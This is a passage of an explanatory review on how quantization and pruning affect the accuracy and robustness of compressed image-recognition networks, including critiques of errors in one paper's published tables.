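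The worst results came from networks that had performed acceptably before their final conversion. Quantization-aware training (QAT) leaves the weights as 32-bit numbers, and a converter then turns them into the integer file that the device runs. With QAT alone, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.3% before conversion to 73.5% after it.

A drop this large is unusual. In TensorFlow's *Quantization aware training in Keras example*, a small network scores 95.52% on handwritten digits both before and after conversion. Abouelseoud and Zhelezina's MobileNet scored 70.67% on ImageNet both times. Da Silva and colleagues' own networks that combined QAT with pruning or clustering also kept almost the same accuracy after conversion. The most likely cause is therefore a fault in how they set up or converted the plain QAT networks, not 8-bit arithmetic itself.

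Whatever the cause, an engineer who tested only the training checkpoint would have missed the failure. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) gives another example, this time without QAT, in a small network that identifies tree species in Bangladesh from their bark. The exported 32-bit file matched the original's accuracy of 95.91%, but the 8-bit version scored 84.27%. The 8-bit file was 3.7 times smaller and ran 2.7 times faster, but the researchers judged this not worth the loss of more than 11 percentage points.

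The choice of converter also affects accuracy. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) compared TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, with Apple's CoreML and found that CoreML changed accuracy less in 12 of 14 cases. Artificially changing the test images increased disagreements between the original and quantized networks by up to 5.28%.

Other faults lie outside the network. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes apps that feed pixel values from 0 to 1 to a network trained on values from −1 to 1. The network receives a bright, washed-out picture with half the proper contrast, so the app loses accuracy without crashing, much as it would on a low-contrast photograph. The ML-EXray tool runs the same images through the device and a trusted reference version, then compares the outputs layer by layer to find where they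 diverge. These comparisons also exposed faulty 8-bit operations in the device software. The safest test is therefore to run clean and corrupted images through the exported file with the app's own image processing.

### Errors in the published tables

Da Silva and colleagues' tables contain several mistakes. For VGG-19 with QAT after conversion, they list 61.33 as both the clean accuracy and the mCE. An mCE of 61.33 would be the best in the study, so the mCE entry is almost certainly a copying error. The original networks' CIFAR-10 accuracies average 83.3%, but another table gives the average as 85.2%.

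The average of 73.5% for converted QAT networks is also doubtful. ResNet-50 scored 62.89% and VGG-19 scored 61.33%, so MobileNetV2 would need 96.3% to produce that average, but the highest accuracy the paper lists for any compressed network is 94.34%. The two individual results clearly show the failure, but its average size is uncertain.

The paper identifies a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network equals or beats on accuracy, mCE and compression ratio together. It reports that no MobileNetV2 is on the front and suggests that small networks may not need further compression. But a MobileNetV2 with pruning and QAT had the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy of all the networks, 94.34%, so it must be on the front by this definition.

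The compression ratio and mCE also compare each network only with its own original, so they don't help in choosing between designs. This MobileNetV2 takes up about 2.4 megabytes, compared with 11 for the best ResNet-50, and is more accurate on clean images. Without raw accuracies on corrupted images, we can't tell which handles noise or fog better.

The smaller differences between recipes are unreliable, because the paper mentions no repeated runs. Its standard deviations describe the spread among the three designs, not the variation between training runs. Results on the small CIFAR pictures, which the networks enlarge sevenfold, are also a poor guide to results on full-size photographs.

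### Combined methods and compiled networks elsewhere

Few other experiments combine these methods and test them on corrupted images. Da Silva and colleagues cite an experiment that tested combinations against adversarial attacks. Robustness generally fell, but combinations were not much worse than single methods. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) found that the order matters for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and that the stronger compression step should come later. TensorFlow's order follows this rule if strength is judged by file size, since 8-bit conversion reduces file size more than 50% pruning does. It is still unknown whether the same order is best for corrupted images.

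Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested quantization alone on crowd-counting networks, but they measured the compiled networks instead of training checkpoints. They ran 26 networks at three precisions under 23 corruptions. Eight-bit conversion changed robustness more than 16-bit conversion did, but in no consistent direction. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images.

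Even on clean images, 8-bit versions beat 32-bit ones in 41 of 104 comparisons. Quantization lowered one small network's average counting error on one dataset from 70.5 to 62.3 people per picture, but raised an even smaller network's error on another dataset from 76.0 to 91.4. None of these networks had extra training after quantization, so rounding alone can move accuracy in either direction. One compressed network beating its original is therefore weak evidence that compression helps.

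Hasan and Peng also measured speed on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. Four of the 26 networks ran slower with 8 bits than with 16, one of them at 0.72 times its 16-bit speed. Converting numbers between formats took up much of the time that integer arithmetic should have saved.
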